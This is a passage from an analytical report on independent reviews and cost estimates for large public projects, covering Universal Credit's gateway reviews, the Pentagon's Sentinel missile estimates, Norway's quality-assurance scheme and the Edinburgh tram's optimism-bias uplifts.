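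In October 2012 the Cabinet Office rejected the department's £55 million proposal for computer hardware and networks as too elaborate and poor value for money, and objected that the department had no clear strategic plan. It then accepted a £2 million version that would support only a pilot. The refusal had a quick effect, unlike the reviewers' recommendations on the same weakness over the previous 11 months, but it only made the department ask for less. The department still lacked the design when the Authority's reviewers returned in early 2013.

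After the February report, the Major Projects Review Group recommended an immediate pause. David Pitchford, the head of the Major Projects Authority, took charge of the programme for a 13-week "reset". His team produced a design for the system and 99 detailed recommendations. The pilot opened at one site in April 2013 and took only the simplest claims.

By then the department had spent £303 million on IT. It initially wrote off £34 million of this, but the Public Accounts Committee expected the final write-off to be at least £140 million. In November 2015 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, estimated that the national roll-out was about three years behind schedule. It expected 330,000 claimants in 2016-17, against an original forecast of 6.1 million.

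The department disputes part of this account. It says it had taken significant steps to repair the programme in autumn 2012, and that the reset happened because Philip Langsdale, the new senior owner, died suddenly that December. Langsdale had reorganised the programme, slowed IT spending and tightened contracts. But he arrived about ten months after the first serious warnings, and the February reviewers still found the problems that reviewers had reported in 2011.

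The reviewers were right about the faults, but the programme could be saved. The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit progress update* concluded that the reset had put the programme on a sounder basis, though at significant cost and with a much longer timetable. The work of moving people to Universal Credit was recorded as a success when it left the government's list of major projects in 2025-26.

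### How much difference the reviews make

In March 2005, the OGC's deputy chief executive defended a refusal to publish the identity-card reviews by claiming that gateway reviews had saved more than £700 million in a single spending period. The OGC was estimating the value of its own reviews, and the deputy chief executive had a reason to make them look worth protecting.

Measuring how much reviews save is much harder. An analyst would have to compare reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones, but governments review their riskiest projects most closely, so a simple comparison could make good reviews look like a cause of failure. Deciding what counts as a saving is also difficult. After the Cabinet Office's refusal in October 2012, the department received £2 million of the £55 million it had asked for. Recording the £53 million difference as a saving would overstate the benefit, because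 the cheaper system could not do what the expensive one was for and the department still had to pay for a national system later.

The National Audit Office measured only whether the department did what reviewers recommended. This is useful because a recommendation nobody carries out is unlikely to save anything. But a high completion rate would not prove the reviews worked, since a department can complete dozens of minor recommendations without carrying out the most important one.

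Colour ratings are the most regular evidence. NISTA's annual report for 2025-26 (NISTA, 2026) lists 189 major projects with a combined lifetime cost of £924 billion. The table compares the ratings in March 2026 with those from a year earlier, as given in the Association for Project Management's article *From transparency to transformation*.

| Rating | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 14% | 15% (29 projects) |
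| Amber | 63% | 58% (109 projects) |
| Red | 15% | 18% (34 projects) |

Another 17 projects were exempt from a published rating in 2026. NISTA attributes the rise in red ratings mainly to changes in which projects were on the list. Of the 42 projects that left it during the year, 38 were green or amber, and new projects tend to start with lower ratings. A fall in red ratings could also have come from changes in the list, so it would not have shown that the reviews were working.

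Not all these ratings are independent. Senior owners rate their own projects every quarter, and NISTA publishes the owner's rating unless it has reviewed or actively supported the project in the previous six months. The totals therefore combine outside judgements with those of people who want their projects to continue. NISTA has begun using an AI tool to flag projects that may soon be rated red, but the tool relies on data supplied by the projects' departments, so it may underestimate the risk if an owner's returns are too optimistic.

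Judging how reliable a green rating is would require knowing how often failing projects had received one. The annual totals do not show this, because they record how confident people were at one moment without checking whether they turned out to be right. In April 2026 NISTA also cut the list to about 80 projects, so next year's percentages will describe a very different group.

### The dispute over secrecy

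The government has usually kept these reports confidential. The main legal test of this policy concerned the identity-card programme, which was controversial for its cost, practicality and effect on civil liberties. The OGC had reviewed the programme in June 2003 and January 2004. In January 2005 Mark Dziecielewski, a member of a group campaigning against the cards, requested both reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Mark Oaten, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked only for the colour ratings. The OGC refused both requests.

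The OGC argued that reviews depend on candour, and that if reports might become public, senior owners would stop requesting reviews, interviewees would be less outspoken and reviewers would soften their criticism. The concern about owners has less force today, because everything on the government's list of major projects must have a plan for its reviews, and the Treasury often insists on a review. The other two concerns are more serious. A junior official who thinks a minister's timetable is impossible may tell a reviewer in confidence, but is less likely to do so if the remark could appear in a newspaper.

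The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, ordered disclosure in 2006, and the Information Tribunal agreed in 2007. The High Court overturned the tribunal's decision in April 2008 because the tribunal had relied on the opinion of a parliamentary committee that favoured publication. The judge ruled that this breached parliamentary privilege, under which courts may not pass judgement on proceedings in Parliament. He did not base his decision on the argument about candour, and he said that the Act assumes some public interest in disclosure, which has to be weighed against any reason for secrecy. The case returned to the tribunal, which again told the OGC to publish both reviews (ITPro, *Tribunal orders ID card reviews to be published*). An OGC spokesman replied that the decision applied only to this request and set no precedent (news report archived by News Sniffer).

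Universal Credit soon produced a similar dispute. In March 2012 the journalist Tony Collins asked the department for the November 2011 review. The department gave its final refusal in May 2012, the same month that the Authority's reviewers raised their main concerns to "critical". It released the report in April 2016 after losing in court (Collins, 2016, *Paper on Universal Credit IT programme the DWP didn’t want published*). By then the report was more than four years old and could no longer help anyone prevent the failure.

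The First-tier Tribunal (2016) heard some evidence about candour from Cath Hamp, a senior manager on the programme, who expected officials to write less and raise sensitive matters orally if their reports might become public. A colleague had predicted that they would write more, to add explanations and caveats. Hamp accepted that both predictions were educated guesses. She knew of no change in officials' behaviour after earlier disclosures, including that of the identity-card review, but she knew of those cases only in general terms. A higher tribunal had already ruled in 2015 that the lack of evidence of a change should not count against the department. This was reasonable because people rarely record what they decide not to say.

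Hamp had better evidence about leaks, though it was second-hand. She said that after a newspaper obtained an early review of Universal Credit, before she joined the programme, staff felt under siege and managers introduced security measures that made the work less efficient. She also agreed that officials can prepare for a lawful disclosure in ways they cannot for a leak.

The higher tribunal also objected to publication because a hostile journalist could select passages from an honest list of risks and present good management as a crisis. This can happen, but in this case the reassuring official statements were misleading. Hamp did not dispute that the withheld documents would have given the public a more balanced picture.

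Much of the conflict might disappear if the government published only part of each report. Candour matters most in interviews, and outsiders don't need to know what was said in them. To see whether a department is ignoring warnings, they need the colour rating, the main recommendations and a record of what the department has done about each. NISTA's reviewers already compile such a record for the next report. Publishing one for Universal Credit in late 2012 could have shown readers that the department had stopped carrying out most recommendations, without exposing any interviewee. Reviewers might still soften their wording, so some candour could still be lost. A similar compromise may be possible when an AI developer asks for redactions in an outside review.

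Publishing ratings does not help much if the government can change the scale. The Major Projects Authority began to publish its ratings in 2013, but its 2014 report put Universal Credit in a new category, "reset", instead of giving it a colour. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), John Manzoni, then the Authority's chief executive, said that ministers had agreed to the label, that it accurately described the programme in September 2013, and that it had given a struggling team some breathing space. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the committee, called the label a veil of secrecy and asked what colour he would give the programme that day, but he said he was not at liberty to tell her.

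## Independent cost estimates in the United States and Norway

The United States and Norway require a second cost estimate from people outside the project team before the largest public projects can go ahead. Britain's gateway reviews do not require one.

A second cost estimate is harder to deflect than a list of comments. A proposer can answer comments one at a time with small additions for items such as software and labour, and end up close to the original total. But if the proposer's figure is $62 billion and the reviewer's is $85 billion, somebody has to identify the assumptions behind the $23 billion difference, and one side or the other must defend them. An estimator who works from the records of earlier projects may also find costs that the new plan omits, whereas a commentator tends to follow the plan's headings. The estimator has also committed to a number that later events can prove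 wrong.

A second estimate doesn't help if it is copied from the first. The estate agents whose valuations drifted towards the asking price also made their own estimates, so the second estimator needs separate data, and preferably a separate view of what the project involves.

### The Pentagon's cost office

The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 created the post of Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 2016 Annual Report on Cost Assessment Activities*. Congress wanted realistic estimates and slower cost growth. The director's office, known as CAPE, absorbed the Cost Analysis Improvement Group, which had checked cost estimates for major weapons since the 1970s. The president appoints the director, who answers to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense and is therefore independent of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which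 propose the weapons.

The main rule, the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, bars the responsible official from approving a major programme for full development, or later for production, without an independent estimate of its whole-life cost. An earlier version also required an estimate before the preceding phase, in which engineers are still maturing the technology. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, lists other occasions that require an estimate, including any military construction contract above $500 million and the decision whether to continue a programme that has badly overrun.

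CAPE has a legal right to the military departments' cost studies and to any records it considers necessary, including classified and commercially confidential ones. A gateway reviewer has much weaker access and depends largely on the documents the project team selects.

The arrangement has two gaps. First, the law accepts an estimate "conducted or approved" by the director, so CAPE can let a military department's own cost agency do the work and then check it. Second, the deciding official only has to consider the independent estimate. Under the U.S. Code's *Director* provisions, CAPE may join the discussion when its figure differs from a department's, and may criticise the department's methods. The director also has a say in which estimate the department uses at formal reviews, as PolicyRisk's *Director* explains, but others decide whether to build the weapon.

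Pentagon leaders have sometimes chosen CAPE's estimate and sometimes the Air Force's. In 2021 CAPE put the cost of developing and buying a new nuclear cruise missile at $16.2 billion, against the Air Force's $14.2 billion. The Pentagon told the Air Force to budget for the higher figure and wrote to Congress to explain the difference, according to Bloomberg News' *Air Force Nuclear Cruise Missiles Seen Costing About $29 Billion* (2021). For the B-21 bomber, the Air Force's estimate was higher than CAPE's, and Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, ordered the Air Force to fund the bomber at the higher level. Both decisions favoured caution, unlike the decision on Sentinel.

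### Sentinel

Sentinel is a United States programme to replace the Minuteman III, the country's silo-based nuclear missile. It covers 659 missiles, 25 of them for development, along with new command centres, software and communications, and work on 450 silos. In 2015 the Air Force estimated that developing and buying all this would cost $62.3 billion.

CAPE's estimate the following year started at $85 billion. Breaking Defense's *New ICBMs Could Cost Way Above $85B* reports that Jamie Morin, then CAPE's director, attributed the gap to scarce cost data and to the two teams' different views of how complex the programme was. Nobody had built such a missile for decades, and many of the records for the last one, the Peacekeeper, did not exist, partly because the Pentagon had stopped collecting cost data on many programmes in the 1990s. CAPE had obtained figures for the Navy's Trident missile that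 the Air Force lacked. For the rest, it used Minuteman data from as early as the 1950s. The Air Force Secretary said she was still reasonably confident in the $62 billion estimate.

Because the data were so poor, CAPE gave both a low and a high estimate, which it rarely does. Kendall approved the programme in August 2016 at the low estimate of $85 billion. *Price Tag Rising for Planned ICBMs* (Reif, 2016) cites an informed source who said that Kendall's decision memorandum left out the high estimate. Early reports put that estimate at more than $100 billion. The Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Replacement Cost Revealed* later explained that this was in 2016 dollars, and that it could exceed $140 billion in "then-year" dollars, which include expected inflation. After leaving office, Kendall told Arms Control Today that he would be "delighted" if the cost fell below $85 billion but did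 not expect it to (*New ICBM Cost May Rise Further*, 2017).

Sentinel entered full development in September 2020 with a formal cost baseline. Later estimates require careful comparison because some include inflation and others do not.

| Date | Estimate | Then-year dollars | 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Air Force | $62.3bn | not given |
| 2016 | CAPE, low to high | $85bn to over $140bn | not given |
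| September 2020 | Approved baseline | $95.8bn | $77.7bn |
| December 2022 | Programme's annual report | $95.8bn | $71.1bn |
| December 2023 | Air Force | $152.4bn | $106.4bn |
| July 2024 | CAPE, for a modified programme | not given | $140.9bn |

The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) LGM-35A Sentinel* (2022), shown in the fourth row, went to Congress a year before the programme ran into serious financial trouble. It put the inflation-adjusted cost per missile 8.5% below the baseline, described the programme as "within CAPE ICE" (the independent cost estimate), and listed no known significant technical risks. But the cash total had not changed since 2020. The saving apparently came from new inflation assumptions, which made the same money worth less in 2020 dollars. The report also recorded that $3.0 billion worth of planned work had cost $3.3 billion, and that the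 contractor had stopped casting propellant for one rocket stage while it investigated cracks in another. The programme office warned that it had not yet updated its costs for 2029 onwards, when most of the missiles were due.

By then people were using the phrase "within the independent estimate" as reassurance, although the estimate was more than two years old and nobody had checked whether it still fitted the programme.

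### The breach and the second look

Under a law known as Nunn-McCurdy, the Pentagon must cancel a programme if its cost per unit rises 25% or more above the current baseline, unless a senior official certifies that the programme meets five conditions. In December 2023 Sentinel's manager reported that the programme had crossed this threshold. The Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR) LGM-35A Sentinel* (2023) gives the new cost per missile as $161.5 million, up 36.9% from $118.0 million. The cost of military construction grew most sharply, from $6.9 billion to $19.0 billion. That increase was about 24 times the $0.5 billion that the programme office had allowed for construction risk and uncertainty in its model for the 2020 decision.

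The Air Force discovered this itself. Its own cost agency had produced a new estimate that put pressure on the budget, and the programme office then reviewed the programme's later years in detail. CAPE deserves little credit for the discovery, though it may have had little information, since the same report rates the programme "red" for late or missing cost data.

In July 2024, after a six-month review, CAPE estimated that a modified programme would cost $140.9 billion in 2020 dollars, 81% above the baseline. Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* puts the cost without the modifications near $160 billion. The Air Force had revised its own estimate only seven months earlier and had every reason to report the full increase then, yet CAPE's figure was about a third higher. Part of the difference between the two estimates may reflect what the review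 learned. Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* noted that the Pentagon has not published its report on the review, so outsiders cannot separate new facts from different judgement. If the Pentagon had accepted the Air Force's revision, it would have planned for an increase of 37%.

Sentinel continued despite the higher estimate, after William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, certified that it met the five conditions. According to the Department of Defense, these were that the programme was essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new cost estimate was reasonable, that Sentinel mattered more than the programmes that would lose money to it, and that its management could control costs. CAPE's director had to judge whether the estimate was reasonable, and there was little doubt about the result because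 CAPE had produced the estimate itself.

LaPlante cancelled the 2020 approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the Sentinel programme, a consequence that no gateway reviewer can impose. According to The War Zone's *Problem Plagued Sentinel ICBM Program Will Press Ahead*, the restructuring was expected to take 18 to 24 months, after which there would be a new baseline.

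The new cost estimate for the Sentinel missile has been delayed. In February 2026 the *National Security Snapshot* (2026) from the GAO, Congress's audit agency, put the cost at $141 billion or more and called the true figure uncertain. The first flight had slipped by about four years, and the Air Force might have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. General Dale White, who now oversees the programme, told reporters that month that the GAO's work was out of date. In April he told a Senate subcommittee that the estimate would be finished in the summer (Salem, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*, 2026). The figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

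Meanwhile the design kept changing. The first missiles will now launch from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, and the first launch from a silo has moved to 2030. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that only four of the 15 critical technologies were mature and about 18% of the software code had been written. It also concluded that nobody could tell whether the 2024 estimates were reliable until the Pentagon had agreed final ones. In October, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) described a possible land purchase that the final estimates will have to include. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported that on 5 December 2026 the new approval for full development was close but had not been given.

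### Why the independent estimate was wrong too

CAPE substantially raised the planned cost of Sentinel in 2016 and again in 2024, but it badly underestimated the cost for the 2020 decision. Its estimators had sensibly added money to the programme office's figure for six reasons, including software, the state of the missile industry and the plan to design and build at the same time. The baseline that followed was still only $95.8 billion, far below the $152.4 billion the Air Force estimated in 2023. Bloomberg News reported a figure of up to $110.6 billion in 2021, which was also well below the Air Force's later estimate, though it is unclear how that figure relates to the baseline.

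Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026) attributes Sentinel's cost growth largely to the discovery that the Air Force could not reuse the Minuteman silos. The official description of Sentinel in 2022 still included "the conversion of the MM III silos". Independent estimators at the Pentagon normally price the programme as the programme office describes it. They can conclude that converting a silo will cost more than the Air Force thinks, but that estimate is of little help if the silo turns out to be unusable. A reviewer of an AI safety case has the same problem if he estimates his own probability of harm for a system whose boundaries the developer has drawn in the wrong place.

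CAPE's high estimate of 2016 proved closer than any later estimate until 2023. This was hardly foresight, since Morin had attributed the uncertainty mainly to the age of the data and the difficulty of the missile, while most of the money went on silos and launch centres. The high figure did reflect how little anyone knew, but a reviewer's range is of little use to decision-makers unless it reaches them. Once Kendall had approved a single number, the official baseline no longer showed the uncertainty, and Congress went on to measure the programme against a figure that looked firmer than it was.

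A cost estimate for Sentinel could not settle the earlier choice of whether to build a new missile at all. Before CAPE's first estimate, the Air Force had argued that replacing the Minuteman III would cost about the same as maintaining it for another 50 years. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had found in 2014 that any new missile would very likely cost two or even three times as much as gradual modernisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle*, a hostile account, says that very few public or independent studies examined the option of extending the old missile's life. The Pentagon maintains that the old system could not meet the military requirement, and cost is only part of that argument. But the 2024 review considered cheaper alternatives after more than three years of full development, when most of them had become harder to adopt.

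### Norway reviews the idea before the budget

Norway's State Project Model has two outside reviews, first of the basic choice of project and later of the budget. The government introduced the model in 2000, after an official study of large overruns in the 1990s. It covered only the budget until 2005, when the government added the review of project choice.

That first review, QA1, takes place before the Cabinet decides what kind of project to pursue. The responsible ministry must compare at least two different solutions with doing very little. For a congested fjord crossing, the solutions might be a bridge, a tunnel and a better ferry service. Outside consultants then examine whether the need is real and whether the ministry has left out a promising solution. They also do their own cost-benefit analysis and rank the options themselves.

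QA2 comes later, before Parliament approves the funding. Consultants check that the project is ready to start and make their own estimate of its cost. They identify the main uncertainties, give each a range, and combine the ranges into a probability distribution for the total. They take two figures from this distribution, P50 and P85, which are the costs that the project has a 50% and an 85% chance of not exceeding. Parliament normally sets the budget near P85. The agency building the project must aim for about P50 and needs its ministry's permission to spend the difference between that target and the budget.

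Norway's finance ministry chooses a pool of consultancies by competition, and firms in that pool carry out the reviews. A firm may not review a project in which it has an interest. The proposing ministry helps commission the review but cannot go outside the pool to find a friendlier reviewer. To stay in the pool, a firm has to satisfy the finance ministry, which has no particular wish to see the project built. This gives reviewers better incentives than BAE or QinetiQ had on the Nimrod. The reports are generally public, with exceptions for matters such as defence.

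The rules originally applied to projects above 500 million kroner. The government later raised the threshold to 750 million, then in 2019 to 1 billion, with a lower limit of 300 million for digital projects. State-owned companies and the oil sector are largely exempt. As in the United States, the reviewers only advise. The Cabinet can pick a solution that the QA1 reviewers ranked last, and Parliament can set a budget different from the one the QA2 reviewers recommend.

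### Four projects in five

The Concept research programme, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim, tracks the reviewed projects. In *Investing for Impact*, Samset and Volden (2013) found that about four in five of the first 40 reviewed projects to be completed stayed within the budget Parliament had approved. This is a good result given the long record of overruns in public works, and it is stronger evidence than the usual claims for project reviews because it compares forecasts with final costs.

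If the budgets were P85 figures, meaning that each had an 85% chance of being enough, about 34 of the 40 projects should have stayed within them. Four in five, or 32, did. With so few projects, a difference of two could easily be chance, so the estimates seem to have been about as reliable as claimed, at least at the top of the range.

The reviews did not necessarily make projects cheaper. A government can improve its record on overruns by approving bigger budgets, and a P85 budget is bigger than a P50 budget. Consultants also have a reason to estimate high, because people are more likely to blame them for a figure that proves too low than for one that proves too high. Comparing final costs with the P50 figures would show whether reviewers are padding their estimates, since about half of all projects should come in below P50 if the estimates are accurate, and far more than half if they are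 padded.

Padding every project's budget is expensive for a government. Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 unrelated projects have normally distributed costs, each with an expected cost of 1 billion kroner and a standard deviation of 0.3 billion. Each P85 budget is then about 1.31 billion, for a total of 26.2 billion. But low costs on some projects will offset high costs on others, so there is an 85% chance that the total cost will be no more than about 21.4 billion. The government would have set aside nearly 5 billion kroner that it was unlikely to need. Norway tries to get the protection of a large budget without encouraging anyone to spend it by requiring agencies to aim for P50 while their ministries control the reserve.

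The count of overruns also misses early cost growth, because it starts from the budget that Parliament approved after QA2. Research by Concept on the early stages of projects has found that the worst underestimation tends to happen before then, between the first idea and the formal budget. A minister may promise a road based on an estimate that doubles before Parliament approves the budget, and the road can still finish "within budget". The American limits on cost growth also miss increases that come before a baseline is set. Sentinel's estimate rose from $62.3 billion in 2015 to $95.8 billion in 2020 without breaching those limits, because the program had no baseline.

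QA1 is supposed to deal with that early stage, but its results are much harder to measure. If the consultants persuade the Cabinet to choose a ferry over a bridge, nobody finds out what the bridge would have cost. Concept's independence is also limited, because its funding comes from the finance ministry, which runs the scheme.

### What the American figures can show

There is less evidence about CAPE's outcomes. In the office's report for 2015, Morin pointed to "fewer program cost and schedule breaches" since the 2009 law (Liang, 2016, *CAPE office releases annual cost assessment activities report*). The office was judging its own work, as the British OGC had done. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate CAPE's effect from that of other changes, including the other reforms in the same law and the mix of weapons under development. A breach is growth beyond a baseline, so higher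 baselines will reduce the number of breaches even if every weapon costs what it would have cost anyway.

The United States also lacks a good comparison group, because the law requires an independent estimate for every major programme, and the programmes without one are smaller and simpler. Norway's threshold allows a better comparison, because projects just above it should differ little from those just below. The comparison would be valid only if ministries had not split or trimmed projects to stay under the limit, and a country of Norway's size would not have many projects to compare.

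In 2016 Morin said that the military departments' estimates had often been 7% or 8% lower than CAPE's, but that the gap had narrowed to 2% or 3%. This narrowing may be the most valuable effect of a second estimate, because a department has less to gain from a low estimate if it expects somebody to check it. Departments also adopt CAPE's figures directly. When a programme to modernise the fuze on nuclear missiles reached its production decision in 2021, the Air Force changed its official cost position to reflect the independent estimate, according to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Fuze Mod SAR* (2021).

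Two estimates can also converge because both teams use the same data, methods and description of the programme. The estimates will then share the same errors, as they did on Sentinel in 2020. Large gaps still occur. CAPE estimated that a new missile interceptor would cost $17.7 billion over its lifetime, at least 36% more than the agency developing it had suggested, according to the Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion*.

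Cost growth continues. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* cites a 2023 audit finding that 14 of 35 major programmes accounted for $50 billion in projected increases, and it describes the likely effect of Congress's latest changes to CAPE as unclear. Fourteen years after the 2009 law, the Service could not point to a measured effect on the accuracy of estimates. The Pentagon could measure this fairly easily by publishing the department's original estimate, CAPE's estimate and the final cost for each finished programme, using the same quantity and the same year's dollars. Anyone could then see which estimate was closer and whether CAPE's ranges were wide enough.

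## Reference-class forecasts and the Edinburgh tram

CAPE's estimators got Sentinel's cost wrong partly because they priced the programme as its managers described it. A reference-class forecast depends less on the description. The forecaster takes the proposer's own estimate and raises it by the amount similar estimates have fallen short in the past. This is much cheaper than a second engineering estimate, and it allows for problems nobody has yet thought of. In 2004 reviewers applied the method to a tram scheme in Edinburgh and estimated a cost well above the promoter's figure. The promoter found reasons not to use the reviewers' estimate, and the tram cost far more than either figure.

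### From past overruns to a budget

The method has five steps.

1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. Work out how far each exceeded its estimate, after removing inflation, and put the overruns in order of size.
3. Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable.
4. Read off the uplift, which is the percentage to add to the new estimate. If the acceptable chance is 20%, the uplift is the overrun that 80% of the past projects stayed within (the P80 uplift).
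5. Adjust the result only if there is strong evidence that the new project is more or less risky than the others.

The budget then follows from a simple formula:

budget = base estimate × (1 + uplift)

Britain's Treasury began asking for corrections of this kind in 2003. The Department for Transport commissioned its own figures from Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI. For their report, *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), they used 252 finished projects in Europe and North America and measured each overrun from the decision to build.

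| Type of project | Number in class | P50 uplift | P80 uplift | P90 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

The formula is easy to apply, but one of the guidance's own examples is wrong. It gives £504 million as the P80 budget for a £300 million metro. The P80 uplift of 57% produces £471 million, and the P90 uplift of 68% produces £504 million.

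The evidence for the rail figures was weaker than it appears in the table. Only three of the 46 rail projects were British. Flyvbjerg found no significant difference between those three and the rest, but acknowledged that three were too few for a reliable test. He also had too little data on light rail to treat it separately, so he judged it similar to other railways. He thought the uplifts were probably too low, because he had included only projects with available cost data, and managers of the worst projects have good reason to withhold theirs.

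### Edinburgh's forecast in 2004

Four months after the guidance appeared, a committee of the Scottish Parliament asked the engineering firm Arup to review the business case for Line 2 of a proposed Edinburgh tram network. The line would run from the city centre to the airport, with a branch to Newbridge, further west. Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (tie), a company owned by the city council, was promoting the line.

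The promoter put the basic construction cost at £257 million in 2003 prices and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of £321 million. Arup's *Edinburgh Tram Line 2 Review of Business Case* (2004) rounded the base to £255 million and applied the new rail uplifts, which gave £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. Flyvbjerg later presented this as the first use of reference-class forecasting in project management.

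The result depends heavily on the choice of class and percentile. The next table applies several official uplifts to Arup's base of £255 million. The two civil engineering figures come from a 2002 study for the Treasury by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, which did not give percentiles.

| Basis for the uplift | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| The promoter's own allowance | 25% | £319m |
| Rail, P50 | 40% | £357m |
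| Standard civil engineering, starting value | 44% | £367m |
| Rail, P80 | 57% | £400m |
| Non-standard civil engineering, starting value | 66% | £423m |
| Rail, P90 | 68% | £428m |

Arup also warned that even these figures might be too low, because the department's uplifts were meant for the final decision to build and Line 2 did not yet have an outline business case. It thought the promoter's reasons for using a smaller allowance looked weak. But it described the general approach as "reasonable and robust" for such an early stage, and tie opened its *Response to letter of 26 October* (2004) by saying how pleased it was with that verdict.

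### What the tram cost

The council then combined parts of two planned lines into a single route from the airport to Newhaven, on the coast north of the centre. It had £545 million for this route. In May 2014, almost three years late, it opened a shorter line that stopped at York Place in the city centre. The council put the cost at £776.7 million. The public inquiry under Lord Hardie, the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2023), called this an understatement and gave a best estimate of £835.7 million. According to its *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*, the council had left out some claims by third parties, compensation to businesses, a pension deficit at tie, the cost of borrowing to finish the line, and related works charged to other budgets.

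Arup's forecast of £400 million, which was meant to have an 80% chance of being high enough, was only slightly more than half the final cost of £776.7 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The forecast was in 2003 prices, whereas the council counted the money it spent over the following decade or more. It was also made at an early stage and for a different line. Allowing for the missing Newbridge branch widens the gap, because the sections of Line 2 that roughly match the finished tramway had a base cost of only £216 million, or £339 million with the P80 uplift. On the other hand, some of the £776.7 million went on moving pipes and cables along the stretch to Newhaven that the council did not build at the time.

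A fairer test applies the same uplift to the estimate the council used when it decided to build. The final business case of December 2007 put the cost of the whole route to Newhaven at £498 million, including £49 million for risk. A 57% uplift gives £705 million if applied to the base cost alone and £782 million if applied to the whole estimate. The second is probably closer to the intended use, since under the 2004 guidance, uplifts are added to a budget that already includes normal contingencies. Either figure would have shown councillors that £545 million was unlikely to be enough.

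Flyvbjerg and Budzier's (2018) *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* puts the overrun at 52% after inflation, just inside the P80 uplift. The reference class did well by that measure, but the council had paid 52% more for only part of the line it had planned. It opened the remaining section to Newhaven in 2023, at a cost of £207.3 million according to The Herald. Together with the inquiry's figure, this comes to more than £1 billion for roughly the route that the council had once expected to build for £545 million. Sixteen years of inflation account for part of the difference, but the 2007 estimate would probably have been too low for the whole line even with the full P80 uplift.

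A P80 budget also doesn't show how far a project will overrun if it exceeds the budget. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that about 6% of the 63 light rail projects in their data overran by 143% or more. Edinburgh's 52% overrun was expensive but not extreme by comparison.

### How the promoter avoided the uplift

The promoter, tie, knew about the 2004 guidance. Its risk manager told the inquiry that he had reviewed it. But in its draft business case of May 2005, tie used the older Mott MacDonald figures and classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a class made up of three road schemes. The promoter's funding was 54% above its base estimate, enough to cover the 44% starting uplift for standard civil engineering but not the 57% for rail or the 66% for non-standard civil engineering.

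According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias*, the risk manager said that the allowance for a non-standard project "would just compromise the deliverability of the system". This is a clear case of strategic framing. The company had advice that seemed to support its classification and openly stated which class it had chosen, but it knew that a different choice could stop the project.

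The company, tie, then reduced the uplift from 44% to 24% by averaging its managers' own judgements of how well they had dealt with the risks assigned to them. This brought back the optimism that the uplift was meant to remove. The company told its funders that it was more than 95% certain to stay within the available money, but the rail data implied at least a one-in-five chance that it would not.

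By late 2006 tie had dropped the uplift for optimism entirely and was using a Monte Carlo simulation instead, in which a computer draws a random outcome for each risk on a list, adds up the costs, and repeats this many times. The final business case put the P90 allowance at 15% of construction costs, whereas the P90 overrun among the 46 rail projects in the department's data was 68%. The simulation may have worked perfectly, but the staff had guessed the probabilities and costs fed into it.

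The company claimed that a P90 allowance was more cautious than the official method, which took the average result of the simulation and added 6% to the total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this using tie's own figures for the route and a planned branch:

- The total was £580.0 million, including a P90 risk allowance of £51.6 million, so the base cost was £528.4 million.
- The average risk in the simulation was £38.6 million, which brings the cost to £567.0 million.
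- Adding 6% of that (£34.0 million) to the average risk gives an official allowance of £72.6 million.

The supposedly stricter method therefore produced an allowance £21 million smaller. The project paper *Risk and Uncertainty* called the substitution "not strictly correct in mathematical terms" but still a useful check.

Outside reviewers did little to stop this. In June 2007 Audit Scotland, the public spending watchdog, reported that the cost estimates had undergone "robust testing". That October a gateway review team from the OGC endorsed the risk allowance and called tie's risk-monitoring system "impressive". The system was much like those on other large projects of the time. Like the auditors Haddon-Cave criticised, the reviewers were judging the process, which can be sound and still produce a very poor estimate.

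Transport Scotland, the government agency responsible for most of the funding, said that a 12% allowance looked optimistic for a rail project. The company replied that its risk analysis had produced the figure. The final business case nonetheless stated that tie had decided, in consultation with Transport Scotland, to leave out the optimism uplift. The inquiry found no record that the agency had approved this and concluded that the business case was misleading. When someone suggested a further £25 million for design changes that December, a tie executive wrote, "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE, WHAT ADDITIONAL £25 M???"

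### An official revision that weakened the figures

The Department for Transport changed its guidance in September 2006. For light rail, planners were to add 66% at the first stage of a project, 40% when choosing between options, and 6% once the design was well developed. These figures did not match the evidence, although it makes sense for an uplift to shrink as people learn more about a project.

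Flyvbjerg had measured overruns from the final decision to build and found that half of the rail projects exceeded their estimates by more than 40%. Under the new guidance, planners added 40% to their estimates at an earlier stage but only 6% at the final one. They also had to add the average result of their own risk analysis, but in Edinburgh the two additions together came to only about 14% of the base cost.

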